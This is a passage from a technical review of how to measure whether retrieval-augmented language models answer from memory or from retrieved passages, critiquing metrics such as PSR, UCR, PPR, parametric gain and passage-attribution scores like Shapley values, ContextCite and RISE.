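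Whether retrieval lowers accuracy also depends on the rest of the set-up. On Natural Questions, Pandey found that search results lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 24.0% to 17.5%. Kim and Ye tested the same model on the same dataset and found that retrieval raised its accuracy from 20.5% to 31.9%. It also raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 14.9% to 31.3%. Kim and Ye searched a different collection of documents and included sample answers in the prompt, so we can't tell how much of the difference between the two studies came from better evidence and how much from a better prompt.

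### Sorting questions by a single answer

Variation between runs can also affect the size of the losses on known questions. One closed-book answer decides whether a question is labelled known or unknown, so known questions start at 100% accuracy and unknown ones at 0%. If a model's answers vary at all between runs, accuracy can only fall on the known questions and rise on the unknown ones.

Suppose a model always answers 100 of 1,000 questions correctly, never answers 700 correctly, and gets the other 200 right half the time. In a first closed-book run, it gets about 200 right, half of them by luck. These 200 count as known questions and the other 800 as unknown. In a second closed-book run, the model gets about 150 of the known questions right, so accuracy on them falls from 100% to 75%. The unknown questions include 100 on which the model was unlucky the first time, and it now gets about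 50 of those right, so accuracy on unknown questions rises from 0% to 6.25%. The model saw no passages in either run, but a reader could conclude from these figures that something had harmed its memory and also supplied new facts.

In general, let *a* be closed-book accuracy and *r* the correlation between two closed-book runs. The expected accuracies in the second run are

known questions: *a* + *r*(1 − *a*)

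unknown questions: *a*(1 − *r*)

In the example, *a* is 0.2 and *r* is about 0.69. Only a model with perfectly stable answers, where *r* is 1, would stay at 100% and 0%.

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, criticises psychologists for a similar mistake: selecting people who score zero or below on a test of awareness, finding that they still respond to a stimulus, and concluding that the response is unconscious. Shanks simulated 200 people with a weak correlation of 0.28 between the two scores. The average response score was 101, and the "unaware" group still averaged 64. Some people in that group had low awareness scores only because of measurement error, so their response scores were less extreme.

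Closed-book answers are less stable for some facts than for others. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) sorted facts into known, weak and unknown by taking eight closed-book answers for each. A single answer gave the same label for at least 98.9% of the unknown facts, but for only 57% to 79% of the others, depending on the model. Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, since one answer can't show that a model knows a fact only some of the time. Still, the result suggests that a single correct answer is weak evidence of firm knowledge.

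*When to Trust Context* (2025) gives the example of a question about the 1974 World Series that a model might answer correctly in 6 of 32 attempts. A test that samples one answer would count this fact as known about a fifth of the time. In those cases, the model would probably still get the question wrong in the next run, with or without passages.

Some evaluators set the model to always choose the most likely token, so the same prompt gives the same answer each time. This doesn't remove the problem, because adding passages changes the prompt. *Do correct answers have stable latent knowledge support?* (2026) used this setting and still found questions that models answered correctly in their original form but not after a change in wording, format, context or language.

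Repeated closed-book runs would show how much of a loss comes from instability. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* recommends the equivalent for medical programmes, which is to measure patients again during a period without the programme. For a language model, the test has three steps:

1. Run the questions closed-book and sort them into known and unknown.
2. Run them closed-book again, with new random choices or a harmless change in wording, and record the accuracy of each group.
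3. Run them with passages, and compare each group with its result in step 2 instead of with 100% or 0%.

Suppose the 7B model in Pandey's study got 80% of its known questions right in step 2. Overall accuracy should be about the same in both closed-book runs, so the model must gain about as many correct answers in the unknown group as it loses in the known group, which would put its accuracy on unknown questions at about 4.5%. The loss caused by passages would then be 31.2 points instead of 51.2, and the benefit on unknown questions would be 3.5 points instead of 8.0. The net effect would still be about −3.0 points, because the overestimates of the loss and the benefit cancel.

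Instability is unlikely to explain the whole loss. Even if it produced all of the 8.0% on unknown questions, the known group would still score about 65% in step 2, well above the 48.8% it scored with search results.

More runs would also give a better measure of memory. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) used eight answers per question to distinguish facts a model gets right at least once from those it gets right every time. A loss on facts in the second group is much harder to attribute to luck.

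### The parametric suppression rate

Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026), in *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, measured distraction loss in larger models, under the name parametric suppression rate (PSR):

PSR = questions right closed-book but wrong with retrieval / questions right closed-book

One study tested 11 models on 1,186 chemistry questions that required one to four linked facts. The retrieval system let a model search up to five times and revise a partial answer after each search. Another model graded the final answers and accepted different names for the same chemical.

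The average PSR was 6.7%. It ranged from 2.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 14.1% for Mistral Large. The published rates and accuracies also allow a rough calculation of the newly correct and newly wrong answers, shown here for three models as percentages of all questions:

| Model | Closed-book accuracy | Accuracy with retrieval | PSR | Newly correct | Newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 3.4 | 49.0 | 1.4 |
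| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.1 | 70.4 | 11.7 | 48.2 | 2.9 |
| Mistral Large | 32.3 | 75.3 | 14.1 | 47.6 | 4.6 |

The three models gained almost the same share of new answers. Claude's overall gain was 4.7 points larger than Mistral's, and about two-thirds of that difference came from Claude losing fewer old answers.

Astaraki and colleagues suggest that models with a high PSR discard correct knowledge in favour of misleading passages, while the Claude models ignore such passages when appropriate. The rate alone can't establish this, because the retrieval system instructed models to answer strictly from the passages. A model that didn't answer from memory after a failed search was therefore following instructions. A low PSR may mean that the model found good evidence, or that it ignored the instruction and answered from memory.

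Some of the losses may also come from instability in the model's closed-book answers. When *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* retested Gemma 4 12B with eight new closed-book answers per fact, 6.7% of the known facts got a different label. This figure matches the average PSR only by coincidence, since the models, questions and scoring all differed. But the retest shows that a PSR of a few percent needs a repeat of the closed-book test before anyone attributes it to the passages.

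Gains and losses can also cancel between two retrieval conditions. Mistral Large answered only about 33 more questions correctly with repeated searches than with all the gold passages supplied at once, a gain of 2.7 points. It solved 13.8% of questions only with repeated searches, but this was largely offset by the about 11% that it solved with the gold passages and got wrong with repeated searches.

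### Gains question by question

Counting answers as right or wrong hides smaller changes in quality. Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, measured the gain for each question as

gain = log[(quality with retrieval + ε) / (quality without retrieval + ε)]

Quality measures how closely the answer matches the reference in meaning, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The test used Falcon 3 10B with BM25 search on 3,600 questions from each of three datasets. The average gain was positive on all three, but most questions had gains close to zero, and a minority had very large gains. On HotpotQA, more than 30% of the questions had a negative gain.

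Retrieval did not necessarily make 30% of the answers wrong, because an answer that is right in both conditions can score lower if the model words it differently. If the quality score falls from 0.90 to 0.85, that counts as a gain of about −0.06, using natural logarithms. A correction that raises the score from 0.001 to 0.90 counts as +6.8, enough to outweigh more than 100 such losses. The average is therefore a poor guide to how many answers got better or worse.

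The differences in gain between questions are partly predictable, so they can't all be chance. Dado and colleagues trained programs to estimate the gain from retrieval, using the question, the passages and the model's answers. Using retrieval only where these programs predicted a benefit gave better answers than using it every time. Predictions based only on the question and word statistics from the documents didn't work.

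In an earlier test, however, popularity had been a useful guide. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, GPT-3 used retrieved passages only for questions about subjects below a popularity threshold, which the researchers set separately for each type of question. The best version, which also used passages written by GPT-3, reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points higher than the best method that treated all questions alike.

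## Measures that credit the remainder to memory

Measuring an accuracy gain requires a closed-book run. Some evaluators try to do without one by looking at the questions for which retrieval failed. They reason that if the model still answers such a question correctly, the answer must have come from memory rather than the passages. This estimate is a residual measure, because it credits memory with whatever the passages can't explain.

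An early example is the 11.8% accuracy that Lewis and colleagues reported in 2020 for questions whose answer was in no retrieved document. Later researchers turned the idea into named metrics. Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGCHECKER*, measured "self-knowledge". In 2025, Carragher and colleagues introduced the unsupported correctness rate (UCR) and the parametric proxy rate (PPR) for models that answer questions about images. Cho and Lee (2026), in *RARE*, added "parametric gain". The definitions are:

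self-knowledge = correct claims that no retrieved passage supports / all claims in the output

UCR = P(correct | miss)

PPR = Acc(random) / Acc(oracle)

parametric gain = accuracy with retrieval − share of questions for which the retriever found all the evidence

Suppose a retriever returns three passages about Colin Kaepernick, none marked as gold, and the model answers "San Francisco 49ers". All of these metrics would count that answer towards memory. But an annotator may have missed that one of the passages names the team, or a passage may hint at it by mentioning San Francisco. On a question with few possible answers, the model may also have guessed. Such cases make the metrics overestimate how much the model relies on memory.

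In other cases, these measures underestimate the role of memory. If the retrieved passages lead the model to refuse or give a different answer, the measures don't count an answer it remembers. Most of them also attribute no correct answers to memory when retrieval succeeds, since the model could have read the answer.

### Claims that no passage supports

Ru and colleagues designed RAGChecker to find which part of a RAG system causes errors in long answers. Llama 3 70B splits each answer into claims, then checks whether the reference answer supports each claim and whether any retrieved passage does. A claim that the passages support counts as faithful to the context. The remaining claims count as self-knowledge if correct and as hallucination if wrong.

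The researchers combined two retrievers with four models and ran them on 4,162 questions from ten fields. The share of GPT-4's claims that counted as self-knowledge was 3.4% with BM25 and 1.4% with E5-Mistral, a stronger retriever. For the other three models, it fell from 1.7% or 1.8% to 0.8%. The models' memories were the same with both retrievers, but E5-Mistral raised the share of reference claims that the passages covered from 74.0% to 83.5%, which left fewer correct claims to credit to memory.

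Coverage doesn't explain the whole fall in GPT-4's self-knowledge. The uncovered share fell from 26.0% to 16.5%, and self-knowledge would have been about 2.2% if it had fallen in proportion. The claims that even E5-Mistral failed to cover may have been more obscure, or GPT-4 may have kept closer to the text when the text was better, but the score would be the same either way.

According to Ru and colleagues, a correct claim that no passage supports "can only be based on" the model's own knowledge. But a model can also infer a claim by combining two passages that don't support it individually, or repeat something stated in the question. The checker can also make mistakes, and even a low error rate matters here. With E5-Mistral, 62.0% of GPT-4's claims were correct, and passages supported nearly all of those. If the checker wrongly rejected 2% of the supported claims, this would account for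 about 1.2 points of the 1.4% credited to the model's own knowledge.

GPT-4 could also have already known many of the claims that the retrieved text supports. With BM25, these made up 87.9% of its claims, including any that it would have made without the retrieved text. The self-knowledge score of 3.4% could therefore be far too low as an estimate of how much GPT-4 knew. This matters less for Ru and colleagues' purposes, because they treat a low score as desirable in a system that should depend on its documents.

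### Parametric gain

Repeated facts can badly distort a residual measure. If the only gold passage is the one a question was written from, a retriever that returns another copy of the fact is scored as a miss, and the model's correct answer appears to come from memory. In the company filings that Cho and Lee used, 63.2% of the sampled facts also appeared in another passage, compared with 1.4% in a sample of Wikipedia. Their method, RARE, builds tests from collections with many repeated facts. It splits passages into single facts, searches for similar facts elsewhere and has a language model judge which ones are equivalent. Passages with an equivalent fact also count as gold.

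Language models generated 2,418 questions from company filings, US law, patents and Wikipedia. Each question needs one to four facts and counts as a hit only if the top ten passages include the evidence for all of them. GPT-5 Mini answered the questions and GPT-5 graded the answers. The table shows the results in percent or percentage points, averaged over nine retrievers.

| Collection | Closed-book accuracy | Accuracy with retrieval | Hits | Accuracy gain | Parametric gain |
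|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 73.7 | 80.8 | 80.9 | +7.1 | −0.07 |
| Company filings | 42.3 | 55.9 | 42.5 | +13.5 | +13.4 |
| US law | 26.1 | 45.8 | 34.8 | +19.7 | +11.0 |
| Patents | 25.0 | 58.4 | 60.6 | +33.4 | −2.2 |

The parametric gain doesn't track how many questions the model can answer from memory. GPT-5 Mini could answer about as many from memory in patents as in law, but the gains for those two domains are 13 points apart. It could answer by far the most about Wikipedia, where the gain is almost zero.

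A short derivation explains this. Let *r* be the share of hits, *a*₁ the accuracy on hits and *a*₀ the accuracy on misses. Then

accuracy with retrieval = *r a*₁ + (1 − *r*)*a*₀

Subtracting *r* gives

parametric gain = (1 − *r*)*a*₀ − *r*(1 − *a*₁)

The first term is the share of all questions that the model gets right despite a retrieval miss, and the second is the share that it gets wrong despite having the evidence in the prompt. The gain is zero whenever the two are equal. Suppose that 80% of questions are hits, and that the model is right on 90% of the hits and 40% of the misses. Both terms are then 8 points, so the gain is zero despite the correct answers on misses. If the model became better at reading and got 95% of the hits right, the gain would rise to 4 points with no change in its use of memory.

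On Wikipedia, GPT-5 Mini made little use of memory after a miss. On questions it had answered correctly closed-book, it was right only 9.6% of the time when retrieval failed to find all the evidence. Cho and Lee attribute this to excessive refusal, with the model deferring to whatever passages it had. The models in *IRB*, where the prompt allowed answers from memory, did far better. If GPT-5 Mini did about as badly on the other misses, it got 1.8% of all questions right after a miss and 1.9% wrong after a hit, so the two shares nearly cancelled.

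But retrieval missed on only 19.1% of the Wikipedia questions, and the model could answer 73.7% from memory. For at least 54.6% of the questions, then, retrieval hit and the model could also answer from memory. Either memory or the passages could have produced those answers, but the parametric gain attributes them all to retrieval.

The patent results show more clearly how the gain can hide the use of memory. Retrieval hit on 60.6% of the patent questions and the model knew only 25.0% closed-book, so at least 35.6% were hits that it had got wrong closed-book. Its accuracy on such questions was 71.3%, so reading failures lowered its overall accuracy by at least 10 points. Since the gain was −2.2, the model must have answered at least 8% of all questions correctly after a miss. Some of those answers very likely came from memory, because when retrieval missed in the patent, law and filings collections,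 the model still gave about half of the answers it knew.

The opposite mistake is possible with company filings, where the gain of 13.4 points looks like a large contribution from memory. A miss there can still include some of the evidence. The retrievers found all the required passages for 42.5% of the questions, but 67.0% of the required passages on average, so a miss still had about 43% of them on average. The model also correctly answered 24.9% of the questions for which retrieval was incomplete and its closed-book answer had been wrong. Cho and Lee call these answers complementary because neither source was enough alone, but the parametric gain includes them in full.

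The same table supports two breakdowns of accuracy on Wikipedia. If the evaluator starts from closed-book accuracy, memory accounts for 73.7 points and retrieval adds 7.1. If the evaluator starts from hits, retrieval accounts for 80.9 points and memory adds nothing. Both are correct, because when most questions can be answered from either source, whichever source the evaluator counts first gets nearly all the credit. Cho and Lee say both gains are small on Wikipedia because of this overlap.

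### What can change UCR

UCR leaves the hits out altogether, so reading failures on hits can't cancel the successes on misses. What remains is still a mixture. Some misses contain sufficient context, meaning enough information to answer the question even though nobody marked it as gold. Let *e* be their share and *s* the model's accuracy on them. On the other misses, let *k* be the share of questions that the model knows closed-book, *d* the distraction loss on those, and *g* the share of unknown questions that it gets right by luck. Then

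UCR = *es* + (1 − *e*)[*k*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *k*)*g*]

Only *k*(1 − *d*), the knowledge that survives distraction, reflects memory. The table starts from *e* = 0.1, *s* = 0.8, *k* = 0.4, *d* = 0.5 and *g* = 0.05, then keeps *k*, the model's knowledge, at 40% and changes the other values. The last column shows what share of the correct answers on misses came from memory, counting an answer as read if the evidence was there.

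| Change | UCR | Share from memory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 63% |
| More unmarked evidence (*e* = 0.4) | 0.46 | 26% |
| Less distraction (*d* = 0.1) | 0.43 | 75% |
| Yes-or-no questions (*g* = 0.5) | 0.53 | 34% |
| Refusal whenever the evidence is absent (*d* = 1, *g* = 0) | 0.08 | 0% |

As unmarked evidence increases, UCR rises by more than half while the number of remembered answers falls. UCR can also be right by coincidence. At *e* = 0.3, it equals the model's knowledge, 0.40, because the answers the model read offset those it lost to distraction.

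A better retriever can raise *e* without any change in the labels. Suppose that for 40 of 1,000 questions, the retriever returns unmarked evidence in place of the gold passage. These 40 are 10% of the misses for a weak retriever with 400 misses, but 40% for a strong one with 100 misses that include the same 40. UCR then rises from 0.29 to 0.46, as in the first two rows, while the number of correct answers on misses falls from about 115 to 46 because there are fewer misses. An evaluator who divides by misses, as in UCR, would report more reliance on memory after the upgrade, and one who divides by all questions would report less. RAGChecker's self-knowledge score divides by all questions, and it fell with the better retriever.

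The last row of the table depends on the instruction. Cuconasu and colleagues instructed models to respond "NO-RES" when the documents lacked the answer, and measured the rejection rate, the share of such questions on which a model did so. A rejected question can't add to a model's UCR unless the output also includes the answer. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would have a rejection rate of 100% and a UCR of zero, no matter how many of the answers it had memorized.

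IRPAPERS, a test described by van Luijt (2026), illustrates how much "wrong" pages can help. It has 180 questions about details in 166 scientific papers and lets a system read the pages as text or as images. According to a summary by the benchmark site CodeSOTA, GPT-4.1 scored 0.16 with no pages, 0.39 with the text of "hard negative" pages, which resemble the right page but aren't it, and 0.74 with the text of the right page.

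A residual measure would credit all of that 0.39 to memory, more than twice what the model achieved from memory alone. The score probably came instead from supporting material in related papers, which is how CodeSOTA explains why five retrieved text pages scored 0.82, higher than the right page alone. When the pages were images, the hard negatives scored 0.12 and the right page 0.68. Dividing the hard-negative score by the right-page score, in the manner of PPR, gives 0.53 for text and 0.18 for images, even though GPT-4.1 had the same memory in both cases.

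### The WebQA study

WebQA is a set of questions that people can answer from web images and their captions. Each question comes with some sources labelled correct and others labelled as distractors. Carragher and colleagues gave these questions to GPT-4o and to Qwen2, an open model that can also read images. They also tested a version of Qwen2 they had fine-tuned (trained further) on WebQA, and MH-VoLTA, a much smaller model they had trained to choose its answer from a list of keywords.

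The table shows UCR for each model. Recall here is the share of retrieved sources that are correct. CLIP, CLIP-DPR and UniVL-DR are programs that match images to text, and the last two were trained on WebQA.

| Retriever | Recall | GPT-4o | Qwen2 | Qwen2, fine-tuned | MH-VoLTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random distractors | 0.00 | 0.174 | 0.260 | 0.449 | 0.595 |
| CLIP | 0.46 | Not given | 0.328 | 0.467 | 0.617 |
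| CLIP-DPR | 0.77 | Not given | 0.420 | 0.517 | 0.643 |
| UniVL-DR | 0.80 | 0.420 | 0.438 | 0.521 | 0.616 |

GPT-4o's UCR more than doubled when UniVL-DR replaced the random retriever, and Qwen2's rose by two-thirds. If UCR measured memory, these results would mean that a better retriever made both models remember more. Carragher and colleagues call this a paradox and attribute it to label errors, because sources labelled as distractors often contain enough evidence for the right answer. The rise in UCR is the effect of a higher *e*.

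However, the set of questions changed along with the sources. With random distractors every question is a miss, so 0.174 is GPT-4o's accuracy on the whole set. UniVL-DR finds most of the correct sources, so its misses are probably no more than about a fifth of the questions, and they may not be typical. Popularity would lower UCR, since models tend to know less about the subjects that a good retriever fails to find. Among the questions that Carragher and colleagues sort by type, 62% need only a yes or no, and the rest ask for a colour, a number or a shape. If yes-or-no questions made up an even larger share of UniVL-DR's misses, the answers would be easier to guess, which would raise UCR without any label errors.

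Refusals could have the same effect. GPT-4o may decline to answer when the images are clearly off topic but attempt an answer when they look relevant, and a guess on a yes-or-no question is right half the time. MH-VoLTA can't decline because it always picks a keyword, and its UCR barely changed.

The published figures allow a rough test of whether label errors are enough. UniVL-DR returns the same images whichever model reads them, so *e* should be the same for all four models if they answered the same questions. Suppose that each model does as well on misses with unmarked evidence as it does with gold sources, and as well on the other misses as with random ones:

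UCR = *e* × Acc(oracle) + (1 − *e*) × Acc(random)

Accuracy with gold sources, derived from PPR, is about 54% for GPT-4o, 49% for Qwen2, 58% for the fine-tuned Qwen2 and 73% for MH-VoLTA. Solving for *e* gives 67%, 77%, 54% and 16% respectively. No single rate of label errors fits all four, so something else must have contributed, such as the choice of questions, fewer refusals or differences in how well the models read the unmarked images. The first three estimates are also very high. A rate above 50% could occur among the few recorded failures of a good retriever, but it would mean that most of UniVL-DR's recorded failures were really successes.

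Carragher and colleagues could distinguish between the explanations using runs they already have, by looking up GPT-4o's accuracy with random distractors on only the questions that UniVL-DR missed. If that accuracy is close to 0.17, the questions are typical and the new images account for the difference. If it is close to 0.42, the missed questions were easier to begin with.

GPT-4o also served as its own retriever, with a UCR of 0.259. The prompt gave it the candidate sources, asked for a one-word answer and then asked which sources it had used, so a miss meant that GPT-4o named the wrong sources. If the researchers scored the answer from that same output, GPT-4o had the correct images when it answered and could have used one without citing it.

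### Random sources against gold sources

PPR avoids the problem of changing questions because the model answers the same questions with random sources and with gold sources. A ratio of 0 means the model gets nothing right without the evidence, and a ratio of 1 means the evidence makes no difference. Carragher and colleagues report 0.32 for GPT-4o, 0.53 for Qwen2, 0.77 for the fine-tuned Qwen2 and 0.82 for MH-VoLTA. They conclude that fine-tuning makes a model rely more on memory.

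The ratio also depends on how well a model reads its sources. For example, two models might each get 20% of answers right with random sources. If one gets 80% right with the gold sources, its PPR is 0.25. If the other often misreads the gold sources and gets 40% right, its PPR is 0.5. The second model appears twice as reliant on memory, although both gave the same number of correct answers with random sources.

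Refusals can affect PPR even more. The Gemma 3 27B instruct model scored 90.4% on easy trivia questions with a relevant passage and 1.7% with a random one, which gives a PPR of 0.02. The model mostly refused to answer with the random passage, so an evaluator might wrongly conclude that it had almost none of these answers in memory.

Guessing has the opposite effect. A model that knew nothing about WebQA's images, guessed on the yes-or-no questions and got every other type wrong would be right about 31% of the time. GPT-4o scored only 17.4% with random sources, so it must often have declined to answer or given an answer outside the expected vocabulary. Fine-tuning could raise accuracy with random sources by teaching a model to give the right type of answer and to prefer answers that are common in the dataset. Carragher and colleagues count all of this as memory, and it does come from the weights,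 but it is different from remembering what a particular building looks like.

The scoring is also lenient, because an output is correct if it includes all the expected keywords, and extra keywords are not penalised. An output that lists several colours passes if the right one is among them.

### The case for cheap proxies

Carragher and colleagues call UCR and PPR proxies and state the assumption behind them, that wrongly retrieved sources don't contain the answer. The main alternative is to swap answers, as Longpre and colleagues did. This is easy with text, but with photographs someone would have to alter the image convincingly, which Carragher and colleagues leave to future work. UCR needs only source labels and one ordinary run.

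They also suggest using UCR to check the labels. If models keep answering correctly after supposed misses, some of the distractors may contain evidence, and an annotator can inspect those cases. This use is sound even if guessing or question selection explains part of the rate, because the annotator will find that out.

Their argument that the metrics are valid is weaker. They point out that the scores match a well-known trade-off, in which fine-tuned models memorise more and generalise less. But fine-tuned models would also score higher if they had only learned to guess better, so the pattern isn't confirmation that the metrics measure memorised facts. A low PPR also didn't always come with lower accuracy. On the WebQA test set, GPT-4o was 77% accurate without fine-tuning, compared with 70% for the fine-tuned Qwen2 and 52% for the original Qwen2.

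Those results come from the study's first version, from February 2025. The version published that August, *Quantifying Memorization and Parametric Response Rates in Retrieval-Augmented Vision-Language Models* (Carragher, Jha and colleagues, 2025), uses the term "parametric response rates" and adds a comparison between questions about text and questions about images. The rates were consistently 15% to 25% higher for images.

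The results show that models fall back on memory more often when the evidence is visual only if image and text questions are equally easy to guess and their labels equally reliable. The image questions have short answers from small vocabularies, which favours guessing. Their labels may also be less reliable, since near-duplicate photographs of the same landmark may be common on the web and annotators could easily mark one and overlook another. In IRPAPERS, which kept the same questions and changed only the format of the pages, correct answers without the right page were three times as frequent with text as with images.

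These proxies also don't save much work. An evaluator who computes PPR already runs the model on every question with random sources. A closed-book run takes no more compute, and it would show how much of a high UCR the model's memory could account for. Better labels can be inexpensive too. In RARE, finding the duplicate facts in all four collections cost about $97 in language model fees.

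## Crediting individual passages

Residual measures divide credit between a model's memory and the retrieved passages as a whole. An evaluator may also want to know how much each passage contributed, for instance to find the one that misled the model. *MaxShapley* (2025) proposes a score for each passage in AI search engines, so that the sites behind an answer get fair credit.

The usual methods start from a function *v*(*S*), the model's score when the prompt contains only the passages in *S*. The score can be accuracy or the probability that the model gives a certain answer. The methods differ in which sets they compare.

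### Three ways to divide the credit

Leave-one-out removes one passage from the full set and records the change:

credit of passage *i* = *v*(all) − *v*(all except *i*)

Shapley values come from a 1953 paper on sharing a payoff among players in a game. The evaluator adds the passages one at a time, records how much *v* changes when passage *i* joins, and averages this change over all possible orders. For *n* passages,

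φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum runs over every set *S* that lacks passage *i*, and the first bracket is the share of orderings of the passages in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. The credits always add up to *v*(all) − *v*(none). With ten passages, leave-one-out needs 11 values of *v* and exact Shapley values need 1,024.

Surrogate methods replace the language model with a simple formula that predicts *v* from the list of passages present. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, fit such a formula in four steps:

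1. The model answers the question with the full context.
2. Software removes random parts of the context, usually sentences, and records the probability *p* that the model would still give the same answer. It repeats this several dozen times.
3. It converts each *p* to log[*p*/(1 − *p*)], which can take any value, and fits a weighted sum with one weight per part. The fitting method, LASSO, sets the weights of unimportant parts to zero.
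4. The weights are the credits.

In one example, 32 random removals were enough for a context of 98 sentences, because only two sentences mattered much. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation needed for leave-one-out in other ways, such as using a smaller model to discard most of the parts first.

### A duplicate and a distractor

Suppose a retriever returns a gold passage A, an exact copy B, and a distracting passage D. These are invented accuracies for each combination:

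| Passages in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4 |
| A, B, or both | 0.9 |
| D | 0.2 |
| D with either A or B | 0.7 |
| All three | 0.8 |

The accuracy gain from all three passages is 0.4. The methods divide it as follows, with an ordinary linear fit to all eight combinations standing in for the surrogate:

| Method | A | B | D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
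| Shapley | 0.283 | 0.283 | −0.167 | 0.4 |
| Linear fit | 0.275 | 0.275 | −0.175 | 0.375 |

A's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to accuracy across the six orders. A comes first in two of them and adds 0.5 each time. It adds 0.5 when it follows D alone and nothing when it follows B alone. In the two orders where it comes last, it adds 0.1 each time. The average is 1.7/6, or about 0.283.

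Leave-one-out gives passages A and B little credit because the model can still use one when the other is removed. If the evaluator removes both, accuracy falls from 0.8 to 0.2, a drop three times their combined credit. A low leave-one-out score can therefore mean that a passage was useless, or that another passage or the model's memory could supply the same fact.

A adds no new information and gets its 0.1 only because it offsets the distractor, D. Adding A to B raises accuracy from 0.7 to 0.8 when D is in the prompt, but changes nothing when D is absent. Shapley values show a smaller version of the same effect, with each copy of the evidence getting 0.283 when D is present and 0.25 when it is not. Switching to a worse retriever could therefore make the gold passages appear more "important", even though neither the passages nor the model had changed.

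Shapley values add up to the gain by definition, so the fact that they do doesn't show that the model used A and B equally. It might have read only the first copy. The credits also leave out the 0.4 that the model scores from memory, and they don't show how many of those answers it still produces from memory when the passages are present.

The linear fit has a different problem. Because it is a weighted sum, it adds the full effect of each copy and predicts an impossible accuracy of 1.05 for A and B together. ContextCite works in log-odds, which keeps predictions below 1, but it still assumes that effects add on that scale. *AttriBoT* describes ContextCite as an approximation of leave-one-out. That is reasonable when passages work independently, but in this example the fitted credits for A and B are more than twice their leave-one-out credits.

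*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) uses leave-one-out scores in a rule for telling context from memory. The rule sets negative scores to zero and divides each score by the total. With *k* passages, it counts a passage as support from the context if its share is at least 1/*k*, and attributes the rest to the model's weights. If no score is positive, the rule attributes everything to the weights.

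With only A and B in the prompt, both scores are zero, so the rule would credit memory even though the passages raised accuracy from 0.4 to 0.9. The rule can also wrongly credit the context because of a tiny accidental difference, since at least one passage must reach a share of 1/*k* whenever any score is positive.

### Tests on real and invented passages

Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared these methods on questions with ten passages each, five of them relevant. They tried every combination of two to five passages to find the group of each size whose removal most reduced the probability of the model's original answer. On Natural Questions, exact Shapley values found 70% to 80% of the passages in these groups, depending on the model and group size. ContextCite found 71% to 80% with 64 random removals. Leave-one-out found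 only 52% to 62%, and about 60% for groups of five, where a random choice would find half.

They also wrote questions about fictional places, so that the model couldn't answer from memory. Two near-duplicate passages described the traditional greeting in Blimpton, which is to touch elbows and say "Flurp be with you". Whichever passage came first got more credit. The model's answer also followed the wording of the first passage, with "touching elbows" in one order and "the elbow-touch greeting" in the other. Since *v* was the probability of that exact answer, the first passage may have received extra credit for its wording rather than for the fact it contained.

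Wording may also explain a failure on questions that need two passages. One passage named the most popular actor on the planet Aethelon, and another gave that actor's salary. A question about the salary of the most popular actor required both, but every method gave more credit to the passage with the salary. That passage makes the words of the answer likely even without the passage that identifies the actor as the most popular.

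The scores are even worse at telling whether a claim came from the context or from the model's memory. *Cited but Unused* (2026) measured this with AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random claim from one source above a random claim from the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Leave-one-out scored 0.541 to 0.667 across six models, and ContextCite scored 0.507 on Qwen2.5-7B. Removing the whole context did somewhat better, at 0.619 to 0.751. This removes all the duplicates at once, but the model can still draw on its memory.

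Some benchmarks hide the problem because their builders use removal to select the questions. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined a procedure that masks each part of a page, keeps the part whose removal makes the answer least likely, and discards ambiguous cases. The procedure retained 68% of the 115 questions whose evidence appeared once on the page, but only 37% of the 30 whose evidence had a copy. A benchmark built this way contains less repetition than the original documents, so it can make removal methods look more reliable than they are.

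### RISE and unique influence

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, propose a score that repetition should not inflate. RISE, short for Redundancy-Insensitive Scoring of Explanation, tries to isolate the influence that only one input has. The inputs can be passages, instructions or the question itself. For input *C*ᵢ, the other inputs *C*₋ᵢ and the model's output *T*,

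Δᵢ = *I*(*C*ᵢ; *T* | *C*₋ᵢ)

RISE(*C*ᵢ) = Δᵢ / Σⱼ Δⱼ

*I* is conditional mutual information. It measures how much *C*ᵢ helps to predict the output for someone who already knows all the other inputs.

Sengupta and colleagues imagine asking three people the way to a café. The first says to turn left, the second repeats this, and the third says to turn right. The researchers want a method that gives the first person credit for the left turn and the second almost none.

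Their formula doesn't do this. The paper proves that two exact copies both get zero, because each is fully predictable from the other. In the three-passage example, A and B would get no credit and D would get all of it, because only D has information the others lack. Another of the paper's propositions is that adding a redundant input leaves the scores of the original inputs unchanged. The result about copies conflicts with this, because adding B reduces A's score to zero.

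The experiments offer little support for RISE over simpler methods. One test used 20 examples from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, to measure how much credit spread over repeated inputs. Lower scores were better, and RISE scored 0.50, compared with 0.73 for a method based on removing inputs and 0.29 for one based on the model's attention. In a second test, with 30 examples, RISE and leave-one-out had identical averages and standard deviations on both measures.

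Unique influence is still useful to measure, for example when deciding which passages to drop from a prompt. But it doesn't identify the passages that the model used. It also doesn't show whether a passage helped or hurt, because mutual information is never negative. D would get the same full score whether it had corrected the answer or spoiled it.

### Influence on an answer and contribution to its correctness

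ContextCite and the tests by Nematov and colleagues measure how much a passage influenced the model's answer, whether or not that answer was right. When the answer is correct, this is close to measuring how much the passage contributed to correctness, apart from effects of wording. But a passage that led the model to a wrong answer can also score high, even though it made a correct answer less likely.

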